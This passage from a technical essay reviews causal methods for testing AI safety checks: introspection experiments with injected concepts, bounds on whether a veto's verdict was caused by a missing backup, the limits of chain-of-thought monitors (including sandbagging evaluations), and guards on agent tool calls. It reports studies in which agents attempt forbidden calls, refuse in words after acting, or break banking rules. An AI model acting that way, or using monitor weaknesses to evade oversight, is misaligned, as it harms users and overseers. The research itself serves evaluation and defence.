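Even if a researcher changes a state and the report changes to match, the report may not depend on the state. The intervention may have reached it by another path. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, gave this problem its name. Researchers hope for the first of these diagrams but may have the second:

**intervention → internal state → report**

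**internal state ← intervention → report**

Morris and Plunkett give three examples:

| Intervention | State it creates | Accurate report | Possible bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (further training) on risky choices | A preference for risk | "I am risk-seeking" | Training also stores the statement as a fact, which would remain if the preference disappeared |
| A hint in the prompt | The model uses the hint in its reasoning | "I used the hint" | The model mentions the hint because it is in the prompt |
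| Injecting "bread" | The model represents bread | "I am thinking about bread" | The injection directly makes the word "bread" more likely |

The intervention (I), the state (S) and the report (R) each take the value 1 for yes or 0 for no. In both diagrams S = I, but R = S in the first and R = I in the second. Setting I to 1 makes S and R equal 1 in both diagrams, and setting I to 0 makes them equal 0, so no number of these trials can tell the diagrams apart. The results differ only if the researcher sets the state separately from the intervention, for example with do(I = 1, S = 0), which means intervening and then undoing the effect on the state. R is then 0 for the grounded report in the first diagram and 1 for the bypassed report in the second.

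For a risk preference, this would mean fine-tuning the model and then removing the preference while keeping the fine-tuning's other effects. Nobody knows how to do that cleanly, so Morris and Plunkett recommend choosing an intervention that could plausibly affect the report only through the internal state being reported.

They argued that concept injection meets this condition for the half of the model's answer that reports an injection. A vector for "bread" is unrelated to the idea of being injected, so it's hard to see how it could make a model report an injection except through the disturbed state. Naming the concept is much weaker evidence because steering a model towards bread makes it talk about bread anyway.

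A reader of their post found a second path for the first half too. A playwright might bet $1,000 on working the word "aardvark" into a play about brain stimulation. When the scientist in the play asks whether the patient feels anything, the playwright would have the patient say "yes", because that makes it easier to bring up an aardvark. An injected vector may act like the bet. If it makes a model more likely to mention bread, the model could claim an injection because the claim creates an opening for the word, even if it hasn't detected anything. Morris and Plunkett accepted the point and amended their post.

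Lindsey responded by changing the prompt so that a model that detected no injection could talk about any concept. A model inclined to mention bread could then do so without claiming an injection. Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of injections, but this was in only 50 trials, so the result is compatible with a true rate of about 10% to 31%. The bet could still explain up to half of the original effect.

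Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, used a harsher prompt that rewarded detection and penalised any mention of a concept. Two open models, Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B, still detected a moderate share of injections with no false alarms. The penalty makes this result better evidence against the playwright's explanation.

### Saying "yes" for the wrong reason

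An injection might also make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers.

The forum post *Introspection or entropy?* objects that counting answers can hide such a shift. Suppose an injection adds 4 to the log-odds of "yes" (the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "yes" and "no"). For a question like whether the Earth is flat, the log-odds might start at −10, so the chance of "yes" would rise from 0.005% to 0.25%, too small a change to notice by counting answers. For a question that starts at −2, the same injection would raise the chance of "yes" from 12% to 88%.

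The post therefore compares log-odds directly in 14 open models. On average, the injections moved the detection question and the factual questions by about the same amount (a difference of 0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.16). But few models were close to that average. The detection question moved 4.1 further towards "yes" than the factual questions in Qwen-1.7B, and 2.8 less far in Qwen-32B. The post's explanation is that injections weaken whatever preference the model has, so a firm "no" moves towards "yes" and, in several models, an obvious "yes" moves towards "no".

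*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used control questions that resembled the real one more closely. Qwen3-235B was asked whether *another* model had received an injection, whether it felt as though it had hands, and whether someone was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many injection layers, the model said "yes" about the other model as often as about itself. Even at a layer and strength where those two rates differed clearly, it claimed to feel hands in 29% of coherent replies and said "yes" about the cow in 16%. It said "yes" to the real question more often than to the hands or cow questions, so part of the effect remains after these controls, but a raw detection rate overstates it.

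Macar and colleagues tested whether Gemma3-27B detects injected concepts only because the injection pushes it along a single "yes" direction. They took pairs of concepts and injected the difference between the two vectors, then its reverse. Reversing a vector reverses its push along any direction, so if a single "yes" direction explained detection, at most one of the two injections should be detected. Among pairs of easily detected concepts, both were detected 23% of the time, so a push along one direction can't be the whole explanation. The injections may still work by generally weakening the model's "no", which a disturbance in either direction could do.

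### Which of ten positions changed

A task whose possible answers don't include "yes" avoids much of this trouble. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed three open models a list of ten labelled words. They either injected a concept vector at one of the words or changed nothing, and the model had to answer with the label of the altered position or "none". The text was identical in both cases. The researchers took the model's most probable answer at the first token of its reply, so the model had not yet written anything that could reveal the injection, and they didn't need a second model to judge the answer.

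A model whose preference for "none" merely weakened would pick positions more often but would usually pick the wrong one. The main results were:

| | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept injected: names the right position | 54% | 44% | 66% |
| Nothing injected: answers "none" | 89% | 63% | 88% |
| Random direction injected: names the right position | 0.8% | 6.7% | 0% |
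| Word replaced in the text, nothing injected: names its position | At most 3.8% | At most 11.1% | At most 4.3% |

Guessing among the positions would be right 10% of the time. The first two rows average results over six sets of labels (digits, letters and number words, each in order and shuffled), which hides large differences between them. With shuffled digits, Llama named a position on 26 of 30 prompts with no injection, so in that format its claim that something had changed was almost no evidence of an injection.

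The figures in the first row also come from favourable cases. Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength that worked best for each model, screened its vocabulary for the 300 concepts the model located most accurately, and tested it on 100 of those.

This selection also weakens the comparison with random directions, because only the concepts had been screened for being easy to locate. Random directions of the same length as the concept vectors produced no more position reports than no injection, and Zou and colleagues conclude from this that the models respond to what is injected and not to disturbance in general.

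Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, got a different result with a similar task, in which OLMo 3 32B had to say which of nine sentences they had altered. When they used a random direction, the model picked the right sentence 33% of the time, three times the rate of guessing. The model could not answer "none", so a signal too faint to outweigh that answer may still have been enough to favour one sentence.

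#### The heads that decide whether and where

Zou and colleagues then used patching to find which parts of the model produce the report. At the last token of the prompt, they replaced the outputs of *attention heads*, the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They found that 32 *gate heads* in the middle layers affect whether the model reports a change, and one or two *router heads* in a later layer affect which position it names.

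| | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected run: answers "none" | 38% | 25% | 24% |
| The same, with gate heads patched from a clean run | 82% | 61% | 81% |
| Clean run: names a position | 11% | 37% | 12% |
| The same, with gate heads patched from an injected run | 42% | 69% | 63% |

One experiment separated whether a model reports an injection from where it reports it, by patching heads from two other runs into a clean run. The gate heads came from a run with an injection at one position, and the router heads came from a run with an injection at another. The models named the position from the router heads' run in 38% to 40% of trials and the position from the gate heads' run in 3% to 5%.

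These patches provide part of the evidence that the bypassing argument requires, because they intervene between the injection and the report. With the gate heads patched from a clean run, the models answered "none" in 54% to 76% of injected runs, even though the router heads still carried a location. If the injection simply translated into a position label, that location should have been enough to produce a report. Some separate step inside the model determines whether the location gets reported.

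An answer of "none" is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information. Macar and colleagues found the same in Gemma3-27B, where removing the model's refusal direction raised its detection rate from 11% to 64% and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7%. Training a single added vector raised detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts, with no false alarms. So how often a model reports a state depends partly on a threshold that its training happened to set.

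#### How little the task demands

Rubin and colleagues tested how hard it is to find the location of an injection. They trained a linear probe to predict the location from OLMo 3's activations at the point where the model answers. Early in the model's training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right 98% of the time, while the model's own answers were still at chance. By the end of training, the probe reached 99% and the model 90%. The probe scored 37% even when OLMo 3's weights were still random, compared with 11% for a probe trained on shuffled labels.

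So a large injection leaves an obvious trace in almost any network of this design, and a model only has to learn to read it out. This is weak evidence about whether the model could report why it refused a request. The result also depends heavily on the layer injected. OLMo 3 located 90% of injections made at the first layer and 38% of those made at the seventh. Zou and colleagues injected at the first layer in two of their models and the fourth in the other, and a change that early is close to changing the word itself.

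### An alarm without content

A model may detect an anomaly without identifying it. When Qwen3-235B reported an injected concept but named the wrong one, it answered "apple" in 75% of 4,733 cases. Lederman and Mahowald argue that if a model had access to the injected content, its wrong guesses would be related to that content. Instead, both models they tested defaulted to common, concrete, pleasant words.

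They also stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, before Qwen3-235B wrote its reply. The detection rate barely changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the later layers. As Morris and Plunkett had warned, much of the naming therefore came from the vector pushing the model towards the word while it wrote, whereas the detection had happened earlier.

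*Introspection or entropy?* tested whether models can identify an injected concept by asking about one concept while injecting a vector for another. A model that can identify the concept should be more likely to say "yes" to a question about oceans when the vector is for oceans than when it is for masquerades. None of the 14 models showed a significant difference.

These results do not refute detection, but they narrow its use. Engineers could use a self-report of this kind as an alarm that someone had tampered with a model, but not to determine whether the backup veto had relied on the storage listing or on the word "production".

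### Altered text, altered activations and outside observers

Perhaps the models detect anything odd, rather than changes to their activations specifically. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a third kind of trial, in which they left the model's activations unchanged but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Given only the options "injection" and "nothing", Llama-3.1-70B reported an injection on many of these trials too. When they added the option "the text was manipulated", the model performed near chance and mostly chose injection.

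Gemma-3-27B also failed to tell injections from altered text and mostly answered that nothing had happened. The third model, Qwen2.5-72B, had almost never reported an injection even when given only two options. Its failure to tell the two apart is uninformative because it hadn't shown that it could detect either.

The word-replacement trials by Zou and colleagues give a partial answer. Changing the text did not produce the reports that changing the activations did, but one unrelated word in a list of ten is much less conspicuous than a prompt that declares the model obsessed. A test that combined the position task with equally conspicuous changes to the text and the activations would give a fuller answer.

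Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which a model learns, from examples in its prompt, to predict labels that researchers had computed from its own activations. A simple classifier that received only the input words, before the model had processed them, did about as well. The labels followed the meaning of the sentences, so the model could have predicted them without access to its own state. When Singh and colleagues built labels that the meaning did not predict, the models' accuracy fell close to what they would have scored by always giving the more common label.

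In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues define introspection as a process that yields information about internal states more reliably than any process available to an outsider that takes as little computation. They test this definition on a model's estimates of its own temperature. A model can read a wild passage it has just written and conclude that its temperature is high. The temperature did cause the report, which satisfies grounding, but the model lacks *privileged access* because any reader of the passage could conclude the same.

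Much of the disagreement is about what "introspection" means. Singh and colleagues define it even more strictly, as a separate process that takes the model's own processing as its object, because every computation in a language model uses its internal states, including ordinary tasks like judging whether a review is positive. Zou and colleagues reply that under Lindsey's four criteria, detecting an internal change counts as introspection if the report is grounded, internal and not a direct translation of the change.

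For a safety check, privileged access simply means that a model's report is worth having because no easier method does as well. In Rubin and colleagues' test with injections at the seventh layer, the probe found the altered sentence 83% of the time and the model found it 38% of the time. Anyone with access to the activations would use the probe. But the probe was trained on 288 labelled injections, and no such labels exist for most of the states a developer wants to ask about.

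### Reports about ordinary states

Injected vectors are convenient because the researcher knows what the model should report. But they never occur in normal use, and there is less evidence on whether reports depend on more natural states.

*Don't Ask* (2026) examined models' numeric ratings of their own emotional states. Steering a model along the direction for an emotion changed its rating as expected, so the ratings pass a simple test of grounding. They fail on specificity, because a rating often tracked the probe for another emotion more closely than the probe for its own. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) reworded a description to suggest relief without changing the task, and the models' self-reports shifted. Either the reports follow the wording, or the wording changed some real state that the reports then described correctly. Either way, the reports don't show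 how the task is going.

Training on interventions might help. Rubin and colleagues cite Tang and colleagues, who found that accurate reports can rely on signals correlated with the one the model is reporting, and that this training reduces that reliance. One would expect this from the backup veto, where the difference between the word and the backup can be learned only from cases that separate them.

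Another approach looks for the shared path directly. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) infers a model's preferences from its choices, asks the model to describe them, and uses a form of patching to measure whether the same internal parts drive both. If they do, the report probably isn't a stored fact that happens to be true. The work is a proof of concept, but an engineer could run the same test on the backup veto by patching in activations from a run in which the backup exists. If the verdict switches to "allow" but the veto still reports that it found no backup, the explanation and the verdict have different causes.

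## Counterfactual claims about individual cases

When the backup veto blocks a deletion and an engineer confirms that no backup existed, the experiments described so far can't establish whether the missing backup caused that particular block. They measure only the average effect. If the veto fires in 90% of randomised runs without a backup and 30% of runs with one, a missing backup raises the rate by 60 percentage points. But some of the blocks without a backup would have happened anyway, and the experiment doesn't show which ones.

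Each run takes place under only one condition, so if the backup was missing, nobody saw what the veto would have done in that run had the backup existed. Rerunning the scenario with the backup restored, as in a matched pair, doesn't show this either, because a veto built on a language model draws new random numbers each time.

### How often the missing backup caused the block

Every case belongs to one of four kinds, depending on the verdict it would get under each condition. Here are two different mixtures that both produce rates of 90% and 30%:

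| Kind of case | Without a backup | With a backup | Mixture A | Mixture B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | Block | Allow | 60% | 70% |
| Always blocked | Block | Block | 30% | 20% |
| Never blocked | Allow | Allow | 10% | 0% |
| Reversed | Allow | Block | 0% | 10% |

The missing backup makes the difference between "allow" and "block" only in the responsive cases. Their share of all cases is the *probability of necessity and sufficiency*, or PNS. If V₁ is the verdict a case would get without a backup and V₀ is the verdict it would get with one, then

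PNS = P(V₁ = block and V₀ = allow).

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived the tightest limits on this quantity that the data allow. With p₁ for the block rate without a backup and p₀ for the rate with one, a randomised experiment gives

max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ PNS ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀).

The lower limit holds because the average effect equals the share of responsive cases minus the share of reversed ones, so the responsive share is at least p₁ − p₀. The upper limit holds because every responsive case is blocked without a backup and allowed with one, so the responsive share can't exceed the share blocked without a backup or the share allowed with one. For this veto, the limits are 0.9 − 0.3 = 60% and 1 − 0.3 = 70%, and more runs would not close this 10-point gap.

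The engineer's question, however, concerns a case in which the veto fired. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) gives the standard definitions of two quantities for such questions. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that a block that occurred without a backup would not have occurred with one. In the randomised test it is between 60/90 and 70/90, or 67% to 78%. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that a deletion the veto allowed with a backup would have been blocked without one. It is between 60/70 and 70/70, or 86% to 100%. So the engineer can say, though without much confidence, that the missing backup probably caused any given block in the test.

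*Monotonicity* is the assumption that no case is reversed, meaning that removing a backup never turns a block into an "allow". Under this assumption, PNS is exactly p₁ − p₀, or 60%, and the probability of necessity is exactly 67%. The assumption can fail if, for example, the backup file's name contains the word "production" and the veto reacts to that word in the listing. The veto may then block *because* the backup exists. The experiment can't show whether monotonicity holds, since mixtures A and B produce identical results.

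*Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) assumes either monotonicity or conditional independence to get an exact value, and acknowledges that both assumptions may fail in practice. If the two verdicts in each case were independent, 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of cases would be responsive.

### What the log adds

An engineer can sometimes narrow the range of possible PNS values by combining the experiment with the company's log. *Causality in the Can* (2024), a study of Diet Coke and weight, lists the full set of limits. For a safety check, two of the limits that the log adds are easy to interpret. PNS can't exceed the check's accuracy in the log, and it can't exceed the average effect plus the check's error rate in the log.

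The reason is that a responsive case always appears in the log as a correct verdict, whether or not the backup existed. A reversed case always appears as an error, so reversed cases can't be more common than errors. Applied to the two vetoes from the start, the one that fires on the word "production" and the one that inspects storage, the limits on PNS are:

| Data used | Veto that fires on the word | Veto that inspects storage |
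|---|---|---|
| Log alone | 0% to 98% | 0% to 98% |
| Experiment alone | 0% to 20% | 96% to 98% |
| Log and experiment | 0% to 2% | 96% to 98% |

The first veto's 20% block rate under both conditions could also arise if a missing backup caused a block in 20% of episodes and prevented one in another 20%. The log's 2% error rate rules this out, because such a veto would have made far more errors. This holds only if the experiment and the log cover the same kinds of episode.

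Splitting the cases into groups can also help, as Kuroki (2012) showed in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*. Suppose half of the tasks in the 90% and 30% experiment concern live databases. On those tasks the veto fires in 100% of runs without a backup and 60% with one, and on the rest it fires in 80% and 0%. Neither group can contain reversed cases, because the veto always fires without a backup in the first group and never fires with one in the second. PNS is therefore exactly 60%, and the engineer didn't have to assume monotonicity. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) extends the approach to analysts who know only part of the causal diagram.

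### Replaying a case with the same random numbers

If the veto is a computer program, the engineer may be able to see both verdicts for a single case. In principle, the engineer can save the program's state just before the verdict, change only the backup, and run the program again with the same random numbers.

Unfortunately, the result depends on how the program turns random numbers into verdicts. Suppose the veto draws a number u between 0 and 1 and blocks without a backup if u is below 0.9. Each of these programs also blocks 30% of the time with a backup:

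| Rule when a backup exists | Responsive cases |
|---|---|
| Block if the same u is below 0.3 | 60% |
| Draw a second number and block if it is below 0.3 | 63% |
| Block if the same u is above 0.7 | 70% |

These programs imply different answers about individual cases, but a test that records only how often the veto blocks cannot tell them apart. Tian and Pearl made the general point that probabilities of causation depend on the functions connecting cause and effect, even without confounding.

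For language models, researchers often use the *Gumbel-max* construction. A model gives each possible next token v a score λ_v, called a logit. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) describes the choice of token as

token = the v with the largest λ_v + U_v,

where each U_v is an independent random number from a fixed distribution, the Gumbel distribution. Choosing tokens this way reproduces the model's probabilities exactly. It also separates the model's scores, which depend on the prompt, from the noise, which doesn't. A tester can therefore change the prompt and keep the noise.

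If a veto answers with one token, "block" or "allow", a 90% chance of "block" without a backup means that the score for "block" exceeds the score for "allow" by ln 9, or about 2.20. A 30% chance with a backup means that it falls below the score for "allow" by about 0.85. If d is the noise for "allow" minus the noise for "block", the veto blocks without a backup when d is below 2.20, and with one when d is below −0.85. Any d that leads to a block with a backup therefore also leads to one without. So with two possible verdicts, the Gumbel construction rules out reversed cases, and PNS is exactly 60%. That figure is exact because the construction has monotonicity built in, not because of anything the engineer learned about the veto.

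Usually nobody recorded the noise, so the engineer has to infer it from the verdict. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) uses *hindsight Gumbel sampling*, which draws noise values consistent with the text the model produced and then generates the counterfactual text from them. If the veto blocked without a backup, the engineer knows only that d was below 2.20. In a third of the draws consistent with that, d is also below −0.85, so the probability that the veto would still have blocked with a backup is 33%, compared with 30% for a fresh run with a backup.

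*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* notes that these token-level counterfactuals always make the observed token more likely. The difference between 33% and 30% is one example. This is reasonable as long as the token keeps its meaning. But if the edited prompt reverses the answer format, so that "yes" means safe instead of unsafe, the counterfactual still makes "yes" more likely, even though "yes" now stands for the opposite verdict.

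Reusing a random seed does not guarantee an exact replay of a case. If the veto generates reasoning before its answer, one changed word near the start can alter everything after it, and the later random numbers then apply to different sentences. A longer prompt or a different batch of requests can also change how the software uses the seed. A tester who reports a replay should therefore state what the program held fixed, including how it sampled tokens.

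### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Some safety checks are meant to detect a counterfactual fact directly. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and a second model, the monitor, can read it for signs of misbehaviour. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenAI uses such monitors on its own agents.

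One way to test a monitor is to add a hint to a question, such as "My tentative guess is B", and see whether the monitor can tell from the model's reasoning that the hint influenced the answer. No one can tell from a single run whether the hint caused the answer, because a model that answers B with the hint might have answered B without it.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines *causal recall* as the share of hint-caused answers that the monitor flags. Hint-caused answers, which are the responsive cases described earlier, are those the model gives with the hint but would not have given without it.

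This definition leaves out some runs in which the model uses the hint. In an example by Fu and colleagues, a model follows a correct hint 80% of the time and would find the right answer by itself 25% of the time, independently of whether it follows the hint. It is right in 85% of runs with the hint and 25% without, so the hint changes a wrong answer to a right one in 60% of runs. In another 20%, the model follows the hint but would have been right anyway. A monitor that flags these runs has read the reasoning correctly, but the runs don't count towards causal recall.

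### Bounds on causal recall

The tester runs the model many times with and without the hint, and can measure three quantities. Let p₁ be the share of runs with the hint that give the hinted answer, and p₀ the share of runs without the hint that do. Let q be the observed recall, the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags in the runs with the hint.

The bounds follow in four steps:

1. **Find how many answers the hint caused.** By the argument for PNS, the hint caused at least p₁ − p₀ of all runs to give the hinted answer. As a share of the hinted answers, this is at least R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁. Call the true share π.
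2. **Split the observed recall.** If the monitor flags a share r of the hint-caused answers and a share s of the others, then q = πr + (1 − π)s. The causal recall is r.
3. **Consider the extremes.** The tester doesn't know s, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If s = 0, every flag fell on a hint-caused answer and r = q/π. If s = 1, the monitor flagged all the other answers too and r = (q + π − 1)/π.
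4. **Use the smallest possible π.** Both limits are loosest when π = R, so whatever the true share is,

max(0, (q + R − 1)/R) ≤ r ≤ min(1, q/R).

The derivation requires p₁ to exceed p₀, and the model, the problem and the monitor to stay the same in both conditions. Here are two examples with 1,000 runs that include the hint, p₁ = 0.6 and q = 0.7:

| | p₀ = 0.2 | p₀ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted answers | 600 | 600 |
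| Flagged by the monitor | 420 | 420 |
| Caused by the hint, at least | 400 | 550 |
| Highest possible causal recall | 400 of 400, or 100% | 420 of 550, or 76% |
| Lowest possible causal recall | 220 of 400, or 55% | 370 of 550, or 67% |

In the first example, the monitor may have caught every answer the hint caused, or it may have missed almost half of them. Fu and colleagues prove that every value in this range is compatible with the recorded verdicts and answers, so more runs would not help. Assuming monotonicity would not help either, because it determines how many answers the hint caused but not which of them the monitor flagged.

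Choosing a hint that points to an answer the model almost never gives by itself brings the two limits on causal recall closer together, because nearly every hinted answer must then be due to the hint. When p₀ is zero, the limits meet and causal recall equals the observed recall.

### The older metric is the upper limit

OpenAI's evaluations measure a monitor's sensitivity as min(1, q/R), which is the upper limit. The reasoning is that the hint caused at least a share R of the hinted answers, but nobody knows which ones, so a monitor scores 1 if the share it flags, q, is at least R. The overall score, g-mean², multiplies this sensitivity by the geometric mean of two specificities, which measure how often the monitor correctly flags nothing. One covers runs with the hint that didn't produce the hinted answer, and the other covers runs without the hint.

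This resolves uncertainty in the monitor's favor, which raises its score a lot when hints are weak. Suppose p₁ = 0.25 and p₀ = 0.2, so that R = 0.2. A monitor that ignores the reasoning and flags a random 20% of runs has an observed recall of 0.2, so it gets the maximum sensitivity score. Both specificities are 0.8, so its g-mean² is 0.8. Its causal recall is only 0.2, and the lower limit is zero.

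Fu and colleagues report that *Beyond g-mean²*, a research note by Guan, Xie and Baker posted on OpenAI's alignment blog on October 20, 2026, derives upper and lower bounds equivalent to their own. Fu and colleagues say they reached theirs independently and had published code for the lower bound six days earlier.

Weak hints cause a second problem. If a hint has no effect, chance alone will make p₁ look larger than p₀ on about half of the problems, and the metric then measures how well the monitor detects an influence that doesn't exist. Guan and colleagues found that this had caused a false alarm in one of their own evaluations. Over a long training run, the prompts had mostly stopped making the model sandbag, so the monitor was being marked down for not explaining ordinary mistakes. This made the model's sandbagging appear to become harder to monitor.

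To fix this, Guan and colleagues split the 30 runs per condition for each problem. They use the first 60% to decide whether to keep the problem, which requires an estimated effect of more than 1.96 standard errors. They calculate the score from the other 40%, so that the selection doesn't exaggerate the effects being scored. With the new filter, fewer than 10% of the sandbagging problems qualified from about step 600 of training onwards, so they no longer report a score for that stage.

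### When the bounds disagree about training

Fu and colleagues used both limits to ask whether training can make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. They trained three models, each in three ways, and had three monitors judge the results on 12 tasks. One method fine-tuned the model on responses that explained the hint's role. Another used reinforcement learning to reward the model when it gave the target answer and credited the hint in its reasoning. The third adjusted the model's own reasoning towards what a copy of it would write if told to explain the hint's role.

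They multiplied each limit by the monitor's specificity in runs with the hint to get an upper and a lower score out of 100. Averaged over the tasks, the upper score rose in all 27 combinations of model, method and monitor, and the lower score rose in 26.

Individual tasks were less consistent. One task gave Qwen3.5-4B logic questions with a suggested answer, and GPT-OSS-120B was the monitor. After the third kind of training, the scores were:

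| | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper score | 52.25 | 64.70 | +12.45 |
| Lower score | 37.84 | 31.62 | −6.22 |

A developer using only the older metric would have reported a clear improvement. Together, the two scores put the true value between 38 and 52 before training and between 32 and 65 afterwards, so it could have risen or fallen.

A stricter test of improvement is whether the lower score after training exceeds the upper score before it. For Mistral Small 3.2, whose averages cover the same 12 tasks throughout, this happened in four of nine combinations. The clearest case was reinforcement learning with GPT-OSS-120B as the monitor, where the range rose from 37–46 to 62–76. The scores are estimated from eight runs per condition on each problem and have no confidence intervals, so even a clear gap between ranges calls for some caution.

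Some of the other averages cover different tasks before and after training. Fu and colleagues describe scoring each model on a common set of problems, but their task-by-task results show otherwise. For Qwen3.5-4B after reinforcement learning, with Llama 3.3 as the monitor, the average lower score rose from 56.0 to 58.9. But the second average includes a contract-reading task, scored at 100, that the first omits. On the 11 tasks in both averages, the average lower score fell slightly, to 55.2.

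Both scores can also be perfect when the hint made no difference to some of the flagged answers. A model might write "I relied on the hint" whenever it gives the hinted answer, whether or not the hint changed its answer. The monitor would then flag every hinted answer and nothing else, so q = 1, both limits equal 1 and the specificity is perfect. With p₁ = 0.6 and p₀ = 0.2, however, up to a third of those flags would be on answers the model would have given anyway. The specificity term doesn't detect this because it covers only runs that did not produce the hinted answer, a limitation that Fu and colleagues acknowledge.

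Reinforcement learning could push a model in this direction, because the reward doesn't depend on what the model would have answered without the hint. One of the paper's examples has the same ambiguity. A model must choose the main selling point for a VPN app that is marketed as privacy-friendly but collects user data. The prompt adds that the app may get fewer downloads if the model doesn't highlight privacy. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B wrote that it rejected this pressure, then promoted privacy anyway, and the three monitors flagged its reasoning in one of 12 judgments. After each kind of training, the model attributed its choice to the pressure, and the monitors flagged its reasoning in all 12. But the app was already marketed as privacy-friendly, so the model might have chosen the same selling point without the pressure.

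## Testing whether the verdict changes the action and the outcome

Even a veto that responds perfectly to the state of the backup doesn't protect the records if the agent deletes them anyway. Testing the last two links in the causal chain, from verdict to action and from action to outcome, requires intervening on the verdict itself.

### Forcing the verdict

In a sandbox, the engineer replaces the veto's output with "block" or "allow" according to a coin flip, then records whether the deletion runs and whether the records still exist afterwards. The effect of a block on the outcome is

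P(records lost | do(V = 0)) − P(records lost | do(V = 1)).

The engineer should replace the verdict at the veto's output, because other code may process it before anything acts on it. For instance, an allowlist might approve every call to the clean-up tool, and an engineer who replaces the verdict after that list won't discover that the list overrides the block. The recording also has to run long enough to capture what a blocked agent does next, such as deleting the files with another tool.

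A second check can hide a dead one. Suppose the database also refuses large deletions from the agent's account, and the engineer wants to know whether the veto is still connected to anything. There are four conditions to run:

| Forced verdict | Database's own check | If the veto is connected | If the veto is disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | On | Records survive | Records survive |
| Block | On | Records survive | Records survive |
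| Allow | Off | Records lost | Records lost |
| Block | Off | Records survive | Records lost |

Only the last row distinguishes a connected veto from a disconnected one, so a company that never switches off the database's check can't tell them apart. But if both checks work, each looks unnecessary while the other is on. A team that removes both based on separate tests will lose its records.

### A refusal in words

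Some systems have no separate veto and rely on the model to refuse. The verdict is then a sentence such as "I can't do that", and nothing in the software makes the tool call depend on that sentence.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six leading models mock tools in six regulated fields, including pharmacy and finance. Even when the system prompt told the model to check authorisation before calling any tool, they counted 219 runs in which the model refused the request in its final text after already attempting a forbidden call. In some of these runs, the model may have fetched the data, recognised it as sensitive and declined to pass it on, which is a fairly mild failure. The failure is more serious with a tool that deletes or sends things, because the call does the damage even if the model then refuses.

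The same split appears in smaller open models. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven of them a tool that fetches a web page. When a model called the tool for a harmful request, 33.6% of the calls came with a written refusal in the same turn. To see whether refusing and calling share a cause, the researchers steered the models along the direction associated with written refusals. Compared with a random direction, this lowered the rate of calls by 71 points in Mistral-Nemo and raised it by 12 points in Qwen2.5-7B. (In three of the seven models the rate hardly moved, but in those models the control was already at a ceiling or floor, so the test says little about them.)

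In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) took requests that models had refused in chat and gave them matching requests with tools available. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the matching requests led to an unsafe call. The tool versions also name specific tools, so part of the gap may come from the wording. The researchers then patched the strength of the refusal signal from the chat run into the tool run. This prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, mostly because the models stopped calling tools at all, and they seldom made a safer call instead.

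Stopping the action may not stop the harm either. In the experiments by Nawal and colleagues, Mistral-7B called the tool for only 7.8% of harmful requests, by far the lowest rate of the seven models. But when it didn't call the tool, it gave a harmful answer from its own knowledge 64.5% of the time. Overall, 67% of its responses were harmful, the third-highest rate. Even a perfect block on the tool would have changed very little.

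### Attempted and completed violations

If a guard blocks forbidden actions, the number of completed violations depends on both the agent and the guard. To learn about the agent alone, a tester also has to count the attempts the guard blocked.

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) built a simulated bank that limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting larger sums. They ran each scenario without tools, with tools and a guard that blocked violations, and with tools but no blocking. Without tools, Llama 3.1 gave no rule-breaking advice. When it had tools and the task required some arithmetic before the transfer, it attempted a violation in 82% of the guarded runs and completed one in 41% of the unguarded runs.

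Yu and colleagues conclude that blocking can conceal a substantial number of attempts, which is surely true of guards in general, but the gap between 82% and 41% doesn't measure this effect. The two figures come from separate runs, and no guard was blocking anything in the runs that produced the 41%, so something else must have halved the rate. According to the paper, the agent received identical observations in both settings and its word choice involved no randomness, so its first call should have been the same. Yet in the paper's example, the agent first tried to transfer $2,000 in the guarded run and $1,000 in the unguarded one. Until someone explains that difference, it is safer to conclude only that the agent attempts violations very often when a guard is present and that many violations go through when it is absent.

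A cleaner design counts attempts and completions in the same runs. Cartagena and Teixeira counted every forbidden call before their guard acted on it. They compared three modes: no guard, a guard that only logged calls, and a guard that blocked calls and removed personal data from the tools' output. The blocking guard reduced leaks of personal data in all six models but had no detectable effect on how often they attempted forbidden calls.

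The second result was close to inevitable because the models learned of the guard only when it denied a call, and a run counted as unsafe from its first forbidden attempt. By the time the guard could deter a model, the run already counted as unsafe. Testing for deterrence would require counting the attempts after the first denial or telling the model about the guard beforehand.

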